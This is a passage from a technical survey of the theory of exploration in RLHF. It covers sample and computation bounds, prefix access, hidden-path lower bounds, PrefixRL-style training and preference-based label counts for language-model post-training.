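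SpannerSampling avoids the search. It draws from the base model until a clause response appears, which takes about exp(1/β) draws, and requests a rating if the response's features are unfamiliar. The rating is the number of variables in the clause that agree with θ*, minus the number that disagree, divided by k. Each rating therefore gives a linear equation in θ*. If the ratings are noiseless, at most d independent equations determine everything the learner needs, and they are easy to solve.

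This does not make Max-k-DNF easy, because the equations come from a rater who knows θ*, and a person who has only the puzzle cannot write them down. A proper learner has access to the rater and can see the same clause responses, but it cannot submit one for rating after seeing it. To get a clause response rated by sampling from the base model, it would also have to use ratings on all the null responses that came before.

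### How much the theorem says about training

The theorem restricts only the policies a learner uses to explore. Restricting the final policy as well would make little difference, because the learner could sample from whatever policy it has found and fit a linear softmax policy to those samples by maximum likelihood, which needs no further ratings. In principle, a developer could explore improperly and then convert the result, so that later answers would not need rejection sampling. But the time bound for the conversion is polynomial in the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large for text.

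The hard problems are also very unusual. Their features encode logic puzzles chosen for their difficulty, and β has to fall as the number of features grows. Nothing suggests that the features of a real language model look like this. The theorem rules out a loss function that guarantees efficient exploration for all linear softmax problems, but it does not imply that a particular training run will fail. XPO's objective is differentiable, and Xie and colleagues trained their Llama 3 model on it by ordinary gradient methods. Training can also be useful without such a guarantee, since Online DPO needs few labels and little time when coverage is good.

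Foster and colleagues leave open whether training could produce another kind of policy that explores efficiently, for example by replacing the KL penalty with a different one.

### An oracle for nonlinear policies

When training changes all of a network's weights, the oracle has no fixed feature vector to return. Foster and colleagues' generalized oracle instead takes a prompt x and parameters θ and returns a response y drawn from π_θ, along with log π_θ(y|x). The learner does not know in advance how the parameters determine the policy.

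Theorem 4.1 still holds if the oracle reveals log-probabilities, because anyone who knows the clauses can compute them too. The lower bound on samples is less robust, because in the hidden-response problem, log-probabilities from the strong oracle would reveal θ* after about d + 1 queries. A general lower bound would need a construction in which log-probabilities reveal much less.

A result about copying language models shows how much access to a model's probabilities can help. In a noisy parity problem, a model writes a string of random bits and then a final bit, which records whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd. The model flips this final bit, say, 10% of the time. A modest number of examples determines the secret set in principle, but researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can find it from examples alone. The task is trivial for a learner that can see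 the model's probabilities. For each position, the learner submits a string with a 1 only in that position, and the probabilities for the final bit show whether the position belongs to the set.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They assume that a low-rank table closely approximates the table of a model's next-token log-probabilities, whose rows are prompts and whose columns are continuations. Rank 2 is enough to express noisy parity. Their algorithm learns to imitate any such model in polynomial time if it can look up the next-token log-probabilities after any text.

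The assumption is only partly realistic. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Golowich and colleagues found that the approximation error falls roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. Their theorem requires the error to fall much faster. Their oracle also reveals more than the generalized oracle of Foster and colleagues, which gives the log-probability only of a response the policy has just produced.

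This last restriction makes it harder to design algorithms. To fit a policy by DPO, a learner must know the probability of each response in its data under each candidate policy. The generalized oracle gives that probability only if the candidate generates the same response again. Even with these probabilities, the learner is not guaranteed to find the minimum of the loss, because the loss of a deep network is not convex. Algorithms may therefore need a second oracle that minimizes the DPO objective.

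Such assumptions are common in reinforcement learning theory. Rohatgi and Foster call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it is correct and fast when given access to a stated oracle, and they justify the approach by the practical success of gradient descent. But the choice of oracle matters here. For linear softmax policies and absolute rewards, an oracle for the DPO objective would only replace a least-squares calculation. An oracle for XPO's objective would solve Max-k-DNF, so assuming one would bypass the difficulty that Theorem 4.1 identifies.

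Theorists can also count the calls to each oracle. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) measures computation by access to oracles that fit predictors, evaluate policies and plan. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) counts model-fitting and policy-optimization calls separately. It reports that the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of rounds T for most existing algorithms, but only as log log T for a 2024 algorithm designed for small finite environments. A similar count for language models would give a third total, for training, alongside T_data and T_comp.

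Progress on nonlinear policies has so far been mostly statistical. Foster and colleagues expect their results to extend fairly easily to classes with a bounded eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many times a learner can predict badly on a new response after predicting well on all the earlier ones. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses this quantity to prove that total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the theorem does not bound computation. Foster and colleagues consider it much less clear how to handle transformers, the networks behind current language models. RepExp works on transformers, but the evidence is experimental.

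### Time and memory in real training runs

In feature-based methods, the learner's own calculations take little compute. When Tuyls and colleagues select a response from a pool of 6,400 using 512 features, scoring the pool takes about 1.7 billion multiplications, whereas a 14-billion-parameter model needs roughly 14 billion to generate a single token.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also has to update the network. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, collects measurements of training in which the update waits for all responses to finish. Generating the responses takes from about 70% to over 90% of each step. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms. On these figures, a whole step takes between 1.1 and 1.5 times as long as generation alone, so leaving out the updates changes the time per step only modestly.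 But Theorem 4.1 is about how hard it is to minimize the loss, and the measurements do not show how many steps a learner needs to do that.

Response length can matter more. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports step times on competition mathematics for Qwen3-14B, which reasons at length before answering. Doubling the maximum response length more than tripled the time per step.

| Maximum length | Generating responses | Rest of the step | Whole step |
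|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 645 s | 331 s | 976 s |
| 16,000 tokens | 1,946 s | 1,189 s | 3,135 s |

Running time also depends on how much response lengths vary, as well as their average. Computers generate responses in batches, and *SRT* describes how a few very long responses delay a batch while many processors sit idle. Two algorithms with the same T_comp can therefore take quite different amounts of time if one produces more of these very long responses.

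T_comp also omits memory demands. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generation speed usually depends mainly on how fast the hardware can move data from memory, because it must repeatedly load the model's weights and the stored intermediate results for the text so far. Those results grow with every token, so a long response slows the generation of its own later tokens and leaves less memory for other responses in the batch.

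## Sampling from partial responses

A learner with prefix access can return to a partial response, or prefix, and draw a different next token instead of starting over. This can cut the number of samples it needs from exponential to polynomial in the length of the response. Prefix access helps only when the learner can get information from the partial response itself, for example from its features or next-token probabilities.

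### The autoregressive oracle

Foster and colleagues define a second oracle for autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time. Each query takes a prefix and returns one token to follow it.

| Query | What the learner submits | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A prompt and a prefix | A random next token from the base model, with the features of the extended prefix |
| Strong | A prompt, a prefix and weights for that position | A random next token from the reweighted policy, with the same features |

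Drawing a whole response of H tokens takes H queries. Feedback works as before, so the learner still has to submit complete responses for rating.

The matching measure of the base model's quality is the token-level coverage:

C_cond = maximum over prompts, prefixes and next tokens a of π*(a | prompt, prefix)/π_ref(a | prompt, prefix)

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so C_cov is at most C_cond^H. It can come very close to this limit. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each 0 or 1, and the base model chooses each by a fair coin flip. The reward is the number of tokens that match a hidden string. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the matching token with probability 0.99995 at every position. C_cond is then just under 2, while C_cov is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰.

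Sampling from partial responses reduces the number of draws needed, even when the learner has already worked out each token's reward. Rejection sampling with complete responses would take about 10³⁰ draws to get one answer from the optimal policy. If the learner accepts or rejects each token separately, it needs about two draws at each of the 100 positions, or about 200 in total.

C_cond can be larger than C_cov because it covers every prefix, including those that a good policy avoids. Suppose half of the base model's responses open well and always earn a reward of 1, while the other half open badly and earn 1 only once in a million times. At β = 0.05, C_cov is about 2, but C_cond is about a million, because after a bad opening the optimal policy raises the probability of the rare good continuation by that factor.

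When each step is a single token, C_cond need not exceed the vocabulary size, since the learner could always replace the base model with one that picks tokens uniformly. Foster and colleagues consider this bound possibly reasonable for tokens, though likely pessimistic. When each step is a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof, there are far too many possible steps for the bound to be useful, so a good base model is essential.

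### Why reweighting whole responses changes the form of the policy

So far, a linear softmax policy has reweighted whole responses. A token-by-token version reweights only the next token, and each position has its own features and weights. A whole-response policy may have no token-by-token counterpart.

An example with two-token responses shows why. The first token is A or B, the second is C or D, and the base model picks each independently with equal probability. Only the response BC earns a reward of 1. The only feature equals 1 when the second token completes BC and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 for both first tokens. The table compares the two versions at β = 0.25, with a weight of 1 on the feature.

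| Response | Base probability | Reweighting whole responses | Reweighting token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| AD | 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| BC | 0.25 | 0.948 | 0.491 |
| BD | 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.009 |

Reweighting whole responses gives the optimal policy, which starts with B 96.5% of the time. The token-by-token policy starts with B half of the time whatever its weights are, because the features do not distinguish A from B.

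In general, the optimal policy chooses its next token according to

π*(a | prefix) = π_ref(a | prefix) · exp(V(prefix, a)/β) / (a normalizing sum over next tokens)

Here V is the value of the extended prefix, defined as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions. V depends on every completion that might follow, and it usually isn't a weighted sum of features even if the reward is.

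The strong oracle for whole responses is unrealistic because sampling from a reweighted policy one token at a time requires the value of every possible next token, and each value is an average over an enormous number of completions. Foster and colleagues note that even the strong autoregressive oracle cannot always simulate the whole-response oracle. This limitation does not affect their lower bounds or SpannerSampling. But Online DPO and XPO draw from π_θ, so counting each draw as one query may greatly understate the computation.

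### MTSS: working backwards from the last token

MTSS, short for Multi-Turn Spanner Sampling, applies the ideas of SpannerSampling to one position at a time. For each position, the learner keeps weights and a set of stored prefixes. It also fixes one arbitrary token, the anchor, with which it compares all others. Each round has three steps:

1. Re-estimate the weights, starting with the last position and ending with the first. For each stored prefix, make a copy with the anchor in place of the last token. Complete both versions with the current policy, have both rated, and subtract the KL penalty for the tokens that the policy added. The difference between the two results estimates how much better the stored token is than the anchor. Fit the weights for that position to these differences by least squares.
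2. Look for unfamiliar prefixes. Continue from the stored prefixes with the current policy, and also try next tokens from the base model. At each position, store the prefix whose features are the most unfamiliar, using the same kind of measure as in SpannerSampling.
3. If even the most unfamiliar prefix is familiar enough at every position, keep the current policy as a candidate for the final answer.

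The order in step 1 matters because the value of a token depends on how the policy continues after it. By the time the learner estimates the weights for position 10, it already has a policy for positions 11 onwards.

Each set of stored prefixes has a limited size, for the same reason that SpannerSampling runs out of unfamiliar pairs. The number of rounds is therefore roughly proportional to the number of features d. The learner also truncates the scores of unfamiliar tokens and uses rejection sampling on single tokens, so the number of draws depends on C_cond instead of C_cov.

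The differences in value that the least-squares step fits are linear in the features if the rest of the response comes from the optimal policy, but they need not be linear under the current one. Foster and colleagues prove that in at least one round the policy for later positions is accurate enough for the linear fit to work. The KL penalty helps because small errors in the later weights enter the calculation only through the square of a KL divergence and do not build up from position to position. The learner does not need optimism because it can explore by returning to its stored prefixes.

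The guarantee bounds the number of ratings by a polynomial in d, H, 1/β, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the bound on the weights, and the number of next-token queries by a polynomial in C_cond and the number of ratings. Neither bound depends on the size of the vocabulary, so a step can be a whole lemma instead of a single token.

In return, MTSS needs the optimal policy to be a linear softmax policy at each token, which the two-token example violates. It also needs the anchor's features after every prefix it encounters. This is slightly more than the oracle provides, although a more complicated version of MTSS could avoid the need for it. The polynomial bounds are much larger than those for SpannerSampling, and Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

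### What a learner gains by going back

SpannerSampling and MTSS rely on different assumptions about the optimal policy, so comparing them does not isolate the benefit of prefix access. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) keeps the problem the same and changes only the access.

Without prefix access, every query starts a new response from the beginning. The oracle may still reveal a great deal about it: the text, the log-probability of each token, or even the full distribution over next tokens at every prefix along the way. Rege proves that all of these forms of access run into the same limit. Take two models that differ only at certain prefixes. After q queries, the probability of any pattern of answers can differ between the two models by at most

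q × (the probability that a response passes through one of those prefixes)

This holds because every answer has the same distribution under both models as long as no response has passed through a prefix where they differ. The chance that at least one of q responses passes through such a prefix is at most q times the chance for a single response.

### The hidden path

Rege applies this limit to a model with one hidden path, a particular string of H tokens. In an example with two possible tokens, the model picks the correct next token with probability p₊ = 0.75 as long as the response has followed the path. After one wrong token, it picks each later token with equal probability, so those tokens give no further information about the path.

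Now consider two such models whose paths differ only in the last token. To notice the difference, a response must get the first H − 1 tokens right, which happens with probability 0.75^(H−1). A learner that identifies the right model at least two-thirds of the time under either one must receive answers whose probabilities differ by at least one-third, so

q ≥ 1/(3 · 0.75^(H−1))

For H = 100, this is about 7.8 × 10¹¹ complete responses.

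With prefix access, the learner can recover the whole path one token at a time. It draws m next tokens after the empty prefix and keeps the more common one. It then draws m tokens after that one, and so on. The correct token leads by 0.5 in probability, and a standard bound shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−m/8). To keep the total chance of error over H positions below δ, the learner needs

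m ≥ 8 · log(H/δ)

With H = 100 and δ = 0.05, m is 61 and the learner needs 6,100 next-token draws, as many tokens as in 61 complete responses.

| Length of the path | Complete responses needed without prefix access, at least | Next-token draws sufficient with prefix access |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 430 |
| 50 | 440,000 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 6,100 |
| 200 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 13,400 |

Prefix access helps little or not at all when the path is short. When the path is long, a learner without prefix access has to repeat all the earlier steps by chance each time it tests a later one. The learner in the last column only returns to prefixes it has already visited and extends them by one token.

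A learner that can score any text it chooses also avoids the limit. It can compare the probabilities of two strings that share the known part of the path and then differ in one token. With two scores per position, it can find a path of 100 tokens using 200 scores. Commercial interfaces often return log-probabilities only for text the model has generated, whereas anyone who runs an open-weight model can score any text. In this example, the difference between these two kinds of access is exponential.

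This result is consistent with the earlier finding that log-probabilities from the strong oracle would quickly reveal the parameters in the hidden-response problem. There, the learner could change the policy it sampled from, which changed the probability of a common response. In the hidden-path problem, the model is fixed, so log-probabilities give information only about the prefixes of the sampled response.

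### When the most likely token is not enough

In the hidden-path example, a learner with prefix access could find the path with even less information. The correct token is always the most likely one, so H queries to an oracle that reports only the most likely next token would be enough. Rege gives a second example in which this kind of oracle is useless.

The model now has a branching tree of informative prefixes. Every informative prefix has two continuations that stay in the tree. One is always token 1, and the other is a hidden token that varies from prefix to prefix. With four possible tokens, the next-token probabilities are as follows:

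| Prefix | Token 1 | Hidden token | Each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tree | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Outside the tree | 0.571 | None | 0.143 |

Token 1 is the most likely token at every prefix, so an oracle that reports only the top token gives the same answers for every possible tree. One query for the full distribution at a prefix reveals the hidden token there, while sampling takes repeated queries. A tree with ten levels has 1,023 informative prefixes, so the learner needs 1,023 full-distribution queries to recover it. With samples alone, about 2.1 million are enough to recover the tree 95% of the time. Both methods are efficient relative to the size of the tree, but the number of prefixes roughly doubles with each added level.

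### The same gap in KL-regularized training

These examples are about identifying a model, which is not the goal of alignment, so Rege builds a training problem with the usual KL-regularized reward. For one hard prompt, only one response earns a reward. It consists of D tokens known to the learner, then L hidden tokens, then one of two final tokens. The base model slightly favors the right token at every step except the last, where it gives both options equal probability.

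With prefix access, the learner extends the known beginning one token at a time and then finds the hidden part by majority vote. It needs only one rating to determine the final token, because if the response with the first option gets no reward, the second option is correct. The learner then knows the base model and the reward, and can write down the optimal policy.

Without prefix access, knowing the beginning does not help, because the learner cannot make the model start from it. To learn anything about the hidden part, the learner must either wait for a response that happens to contain all D known tokens or guess complete responses and have them rated.

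In an example with two possible tokens, p₊ = 0.75, D = 70 and L = 29, each response has 100 tokens. A learner with prefix access can find the optimal policy with probability 95% using about 1,600 next-token draws and one rating. Without prefix access, a learner that uses at most 1,000 ratings needs at least 370 million complete responses to come within β/4 of the optimum with probability two-thirds. This assumes the hard prompt is the only prompt. Guessing the ending is no better, because there are about a billion possible endings.

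The reward in this construction must be about 31 times β, because otherwise the KL penalty for producing such a rare response would outweigh the reward. The required ratio grows with the length of the response. The problem is therefore in the small-β regime, as is the hidden-response problem behind Theorem 2.1.

### Why prefix access can still fail

The exponential lower bound in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, described earlier, applies to a sampler with both prefix access and a reward model. At first sight, this sampler should do better than the learner on the hidden path.

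The two constructions put the information in different places. In the 2026 lower bound, the base model samples every token uniformly. The reward model gives all prefixes the same score for the first two-thirds of the response. After that, the score rises at every step if the response began with one particular string and falls at every step otherwise.

| | Hidden path | Flat reward model |
|---|---|---|
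| Base model at a correct prefix | Favors the correct token, 75% to 25% | Gives both tokens 50% |
| Score of an early prefix | Not needed | The same for all prefixes |
| What the learner finds out by returning to a correct early prefix | The next token | Nothing |
| Cost with prefix access | Slightly more than proportional to the length | Exponential in the length |

The learner can return to any prefix, but early in the response it has no reason to prefer one to another. It has to guess the whole opening string before the first clue appears.

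This problem has two tokens, so C_cond is at most 2. Good token-level coverage alone therefore does not make sampling easy. MTSS avoids the difficulty by also assuming that the optimal policy is linear token by token. When the number of features is small, this assumption forces the features of correct prefixes to differ from those of wrong ones, and the learner observes these features at every step.

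A better reward model can also avoid this difficulty. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* measures a reward model's quality by its Bellman error, ε. The score of a prefix should equal the average score of its one-step extensions under the base model, and it may be too high or too low by a factor of at most 1 + ε. In the hard example, this error is large because the score jumps two-thirds of the way through.

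If ε is no larger than about 1/T for a response of T steps, sequential Monte Carlo runs in polynomial time. The sampler keeps many partial responses at once and extends each by one step. It then copies those whose scores have risen and drops those whose scores have fallen, in effect returning to the better prefixes. The number of partial responses that suffices contains the factor (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)), so small errors at each step matter a great deal in a long response. For 30 steps, this factor is about 300 if ε is 1/30 and about 16 million if ε is 0.1.

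### Learning while sampling

A sampler can also learn from the scores it has already received. Test-time training updates a model's weights while it works on a single problem, using the model's partial answers and the feedback on them. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) studies when this can reduce the number of queries.

The aim is to draw one response of n tokens from the base model's distribution, reweighted by reward. The sampler can look up the base model's probability for any prefix. It can also query an approximate value function that is within a constant factor R of the true value at every prefix. This bound rules out the flat reward model above, which would underestimate the value by a factor of about 1,000 after the first 20 steps of a 30-step response, if those steps were correct.

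Under this assumption, sampling takes polynomial time. Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair showed in 1989 that about n² queries are enough, using a random walk that removes tokens when the response starts to look unlikely. Golowich and colleagues prove that sampling in general requires at least on the order of n²/log²n queries, so no method can do much better. This settles a question Hayes and Sinclair asked in 2010. With an exact value function, n queries would be enough if the vocabulary had only two tokens.

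The sampler can beat this limit if it knows in advance that the target belongs to a limited class F of distributions. This assumption represents the fact that a network with adjustable weights can express some distributions and not others. The number of queries then falls to about

(vocabulary size) · n · √log|F|

apart from factors that depend on R and the accuracy required. For n = 1,000, two tokens and a million candidate distributions, the formula gives about 7,400, compared with a million for n².

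In a simplified version of the algorithm, the sampler writes a response token by token from the average of all the candidates and checks each possible next token against the oracle. If the oracle gives some continuation at least 2R times the probability that the average gives it, the true distribution must give it at least twice the average probability. At most half of the candidates can do that, so the sampler discards the rest. After about log₂|F| such steps, either one candidate remains or the average is good enough to use for rejection sampling.

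Each time the full algorithm discards candidates, it continues from the prefix where the mismatch appeared instead of starting a new response, and it corrects for the bias this introduces. This is partly why the bound contains the square root of log|F| rather than log|F|.

The query count again leaves out most of the computation. The algorithm has to go through every distribution in F, which is impossible when F covers all the parameter settings of a real network. It would need a faster way to search F, as would the sample-efficient search that Theorem 4.1 rules out in polynomial time. The result also doesn't show that gradient updates at test time reduce the number of queries by the same amount.

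### Starting from part of a solution

Developers already use prefixes to train models on problems that the models almost never solve. Rege cites *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), by Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, as work on showing the model part of a known solution. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) develop a related method, PrefixRL, in *Reuse your FLOPs* and test it on hard mathematics problems.

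The method first samples from the base model until it has one correct solution to each problem. It then cuts these solutions off at several points and trains the model both to finish them and to solve the original problems from the start. The training update applies only to the tokens that the model writes itself, so the model does not learn to copy the prefix directly.

On several problems, the model's accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, such as the choice of the right lemma, and then rose sharply. As with the hidden path, a model may be able to finish a solution that it would rarely begin correctly.

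Setlur and colleagues compared PrefixRL with a standard alternative, which fine-tunes the model on the same correct solutions and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. Starting from a version of Llama-3.1-8B, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation, counting the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy on the training problems, without any prefix, was more than three times that of the alternative, a difference of over 45 percentage points. PrefixRL also worked with solutions from a different model, Qwen3-4B.

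Training only on problems with prefixes improved performance on the same problems without them. Theory that treats each state separately does not predict this, because practice from a later state would not change what the learner does in an earlier one. A network, however, uses the same weights for both. In controlled experiments, the model also learned to reject a poor strategy even when the prefix contained it, so it was not simply imitating the prefix.

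PrefixRL also has a provable advantage over ordinary training, which can be exponential in the length of the response. In the example used for the proof, only an exponentially rare response earns a reward. A learner with prefixes first learns the last steps and then works backwards to shorter prefixes, much as MTSS does. But it needs a correct solution to start with. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, finding that solution takes 10,000 samples on average. PrefixRL still requires these samples, but the learner draws them only once and can then reuse the solution throughout training.

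Other methods differ mainly in which prefix they choose:

- *ExTra* (2026) restarts hard problems from the model's own attempts, at a prefix where its next-token choices were relatively certain.
- *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) takes the opening steps from smaller models, to push the larger one away from its usual reasoning. The prefix must not be too long, or the model can state the answer without doing the intermediate reasoning.
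- *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model find the first mistake in its own attempt and then samples several new continuations from just before it. The method outperformed GRPO, and the gains depended on how well the model located its mistakes.

These methods use a correct solution, the model's uncertainty or its judgment of its own work to decide where to restart. They do not need the features or linear policies that MTSS assumes, but the theorems do not guarantee that any of these three signals is reliable.

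### Environments that cannot go back

Returning to a prefix takes almost no work when the prefix is only text, because the learner can submit the same tokens again. An agent that runs programs also changes the state of a computer, which must then be restored too. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) does this for coding agents by replaying the saved actions from the start. The replay rebuilds the files, the conversation and the tool outputs, and the agent then samples a new continuation. Replaying takes extra time and works only if the same actions lead to the same state.

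An agent usually cannot return to an earlier state when it works with live websites or people. If it has bought the last ticket for a train, it cannot go back to before the purchase and try another route. If it has emailed someone, it can write again, but the recipient has already read the first message. Even if it repeats all its actions exactly, prices may have changed and a person may give a different answer.

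The one-step bandit description also fails here because the learner does not control the other side's replies, and so cannot write out a complete exchange and submit it for rating. Each sample requires real interaction, so T_comp no longer counts only computation. For example, a conversation with a customer takes the customer's time whether or not anyone rates it.

The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because it would reweight the other side's replies along with the agent's. Suppose an agent asks a question, the other person says yes half the time, and a yes earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.25, reweighting whole exchanges would make the answer yes 98% of the time. No policy can achieve this if the person's answer does not depend on how the agent asks.

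Part of the theory does carry over. Foster and colleagues prove their guarantee for MTSS in general environments with random transitions, assuming that each action has its own linear softmax policy and that the learner can return to any state it has visited. A simulated website or a sandboxed computer could allow such returns. An agent that learns directly from live users would have to reach each informative state again from the beginning, as on the hidden path without prefix access.

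## Preferences, label counts and wrong rewards

So far, the learner has received scores that are right on average. A learner that receives comparisons instead needs more labels, because comparisons carry less information than scores. If the reward model is wrong, drawing more samples can make the final response worse.

### From scores to comparisons

SpannerSampling already works with pairs of responses, so Foster and colleagues need to change only the step that fits the weights. For each pair, the learner now finds out which response won, y₊, and which lost, y₋. It chooses the θ that minimizes the sum over all pairs of

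−log σ(⟨θ, φ(x, y₊) − φ(x, y₋)⟩)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by z is preferred with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This logistic loss replaces the squared error and is also convex in θ. The learner still selects pairs by their features.

The guarantee is the same except that the number of labels grows by a factor of exp(R_max). XPO's original guarantee, which was for preferences, contains the same factor. The factor disappears when the learner receives scores instead of preferences.

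The lower bound on samples also holds when the learner gets comparisons instead of scores. Scores in the hidden-response problem are noiseless, so a learner with two scores can simulate a comparison by flipping a suitably biased coin. If an algorithm could solve the problem with few samples and few comparisons, a learner could run it with two scores per comparison and solve the problem with few samples and few scores, which Theorem 2.1 rules out.

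### Why one-sided comparisons carry little information

The factor exp(R_max) arises because a learner can estimate the size of a reward gap only from how often the worse response wins, and when the gap is large, the worse response rarely wins.

Suppose the learner compares the same two responses n times. If their true gap is Δ, the typical error in its estimate of the gap is about

1/√(n · σ(Δ) · (1 − σ(Δ)))

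The next table gives the number of comparisons that reduces this error to 0.1.

| True gap in reward | How often the better response wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

For large gaps, the learner always needs to see about 100 upsets. An upset happens once in about 150 comparisons at a gap of 5, and once in about 22,000 at a gap of 10.

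If the better response has won every comparison so far, raising the predicted reward gap from 5 to 10 lowers the logistic loss by less than 0.007 per comparison. With noiseless scores and a true gap of 10, the same change would lower the squared error from 25 to 0. A good fit to the comparisons therefore guarantees accurate win probabilities, but guaranteeing accurate gaps can take up to about exp(R_max) times as many labels.

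Scores avoid this even when they are noisy. A score between 0 and R_max has a standard deviation of at most R_max/2, so 50 · R_max² pairs of scores are always enough for a typical error of 0.1. For R_max = 10, that is 5,000 pairs instead of 2.2 million.

With scores, one can also choose any unit of reward, as long as β changes with it. With preferences, the Bradley-Terry formula fixes the unit, because a reward gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time. R_max then depends on the raters. If even the best response beats the worst only 73% of the time, the extra factor is e, about 2.7. In the earlier example with d = 10 and β = ε = 0.1, SpannerSampling would then need about 27,000 labels instead of 10,000. The bound on samples contains the square of T_data, so it would grow by a factor of about 7.4.

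The factor exp(R_max) is also much smaller than exp(R_max/β), the cap on the coverage coefficient. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the first is about 2.7 and the second is about 485 million.

### Choosing which responses to compare

A learner does not always need to know the exact gap. If one response is far better than all the others, the optimal policy chooses it whether the gap is 5 or 10. The size of the gap matters when two responses are both far better than the usual one and the learner compares each only with the usual one.

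In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) construct such a case with three responses. The base model gives each of the two good responses a probability of 1/κ, so they are rare when κ is large.

| Response | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 − 2/κ | 0 |
| Best | 1/κ | r_max |
| Second best | 1/κ | r_max − 2 |

As in XPO, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the base model, and the base model's response is nearly always the usual one. With r_max = 10, the best response wins 99.995% of these comparisons and the second best wins 99.97%. If both have won every comparison so far, the optimistic learner assigns both the maximum reward and chooses each about half the time. At small β, it therefore loses about 1 unit of reward per round.

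Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the learner stays short of the optimum for min{κ, exp(r_max)/2} rounds. With κ = 10,000, that is 10,000 rounds. Yet the best response would beat the second best 88% of the time, so a few dozen direct comparisons would very probably show which of the two is better.

VPO, another optimistic method, compares two responses from the current policy, which can fail too. Its bonus favors reward estimates under which some policy does much better than a fixed calibration policy. In Li and Yan's example, one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0, and the base model chooses each a third of the time. The calibration policy mostly gives the best response, so to make a large improvement seem possible, the learner estimates a low reward for that response and high rewards for the other two. It then compares those two with each other and learns nothing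 about the best response.

With probability at least 16%, every policy after the first falls at least 1/2 short of the optimum for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the learner allows for. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.05, this is about 243 million rounds. A badly aimed exploration bonus can cause this failure even when coverage is excellent. Here C_cov is at most 3, and passive sampling from the base model would find the best response almost at once.

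Li and Yan's own algorithm compares a response from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, and measures improvement against the latest policy instead of a fixed one. As the policies improve, the learner increasingly compares good responses with each other. Apart from factors polynomial in r_max, log T and the number of possible responses A, its total regret over T rounds is at most about

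τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))

In general, κ and τ describe how well the base model agrees with the raters. Whenever one response is preferred to another by odds of at least τ to 1, the base model favors the worse one by a factor of at most κ. With κ = 1,000,000 and β = 0.02, κ^β is only 1.3 and the exponent of T is about 0.505. Earlier guarantees grew with √T but contained factors exponential in quantities such as r_max/β. Li and Yan conjecture that removing these factors requires growth slightly faster than √T.

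The parameters in "polynomial in all parameters" include A, which is astronomically large for text. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a single fixed situation with no prompts, and the algorithm estimates a separate reward for every response. The theorem also counts only comparisons. In the first example with κ = 10,000, a learner that can sample only from the base model needs 5,000 draws on average to get either good response. Li and Yan treat a draw from an improved policy as a single step, and that policy produces a good response nearly every time.

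### When greedy sampling is enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the exploration bonus. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the base model. It then fits a preference model to all the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that would be optimal if the preference model were correct.

Greedy sampling works because of the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response at least exp(−1/β) times its base probability, so the learner never stops sampling a response entirely, however bad its first estimates are. In simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as methods that add optimism.

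The theorem assumes that the learner has a finite list of candidate preference models that includes the true one, although standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes. In the paper's most general setting, the logarithmic regret bound also contains the factor exp(1/β). This factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5, where greedy sampling is a good method, but 485 million at β = 0.05. Since the loss in any round is at most 2, the bound at β = 0.05 is uninformative for at least the first 240 million rounds, ignoring constants.

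The result is therefore consistent with the proof that Online DPO can fail for exponentially many rounds. Greedy sampling explores passively, and passive exploration may need on the order of exp(1/β) rounds when coverage is as poor as possible. The learner draws only two responses per round, but the bound does not include the computation needed to draw them.

### Fewer labels in trained models

Researchers have reduced the number of labels needed by choosing comparisons more carefully. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that used 200,000. For each prompt, their learner draws 16 responses and uses 100 small reward networks to predict the likely winner of every pair. It then requests a label for the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative.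 The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

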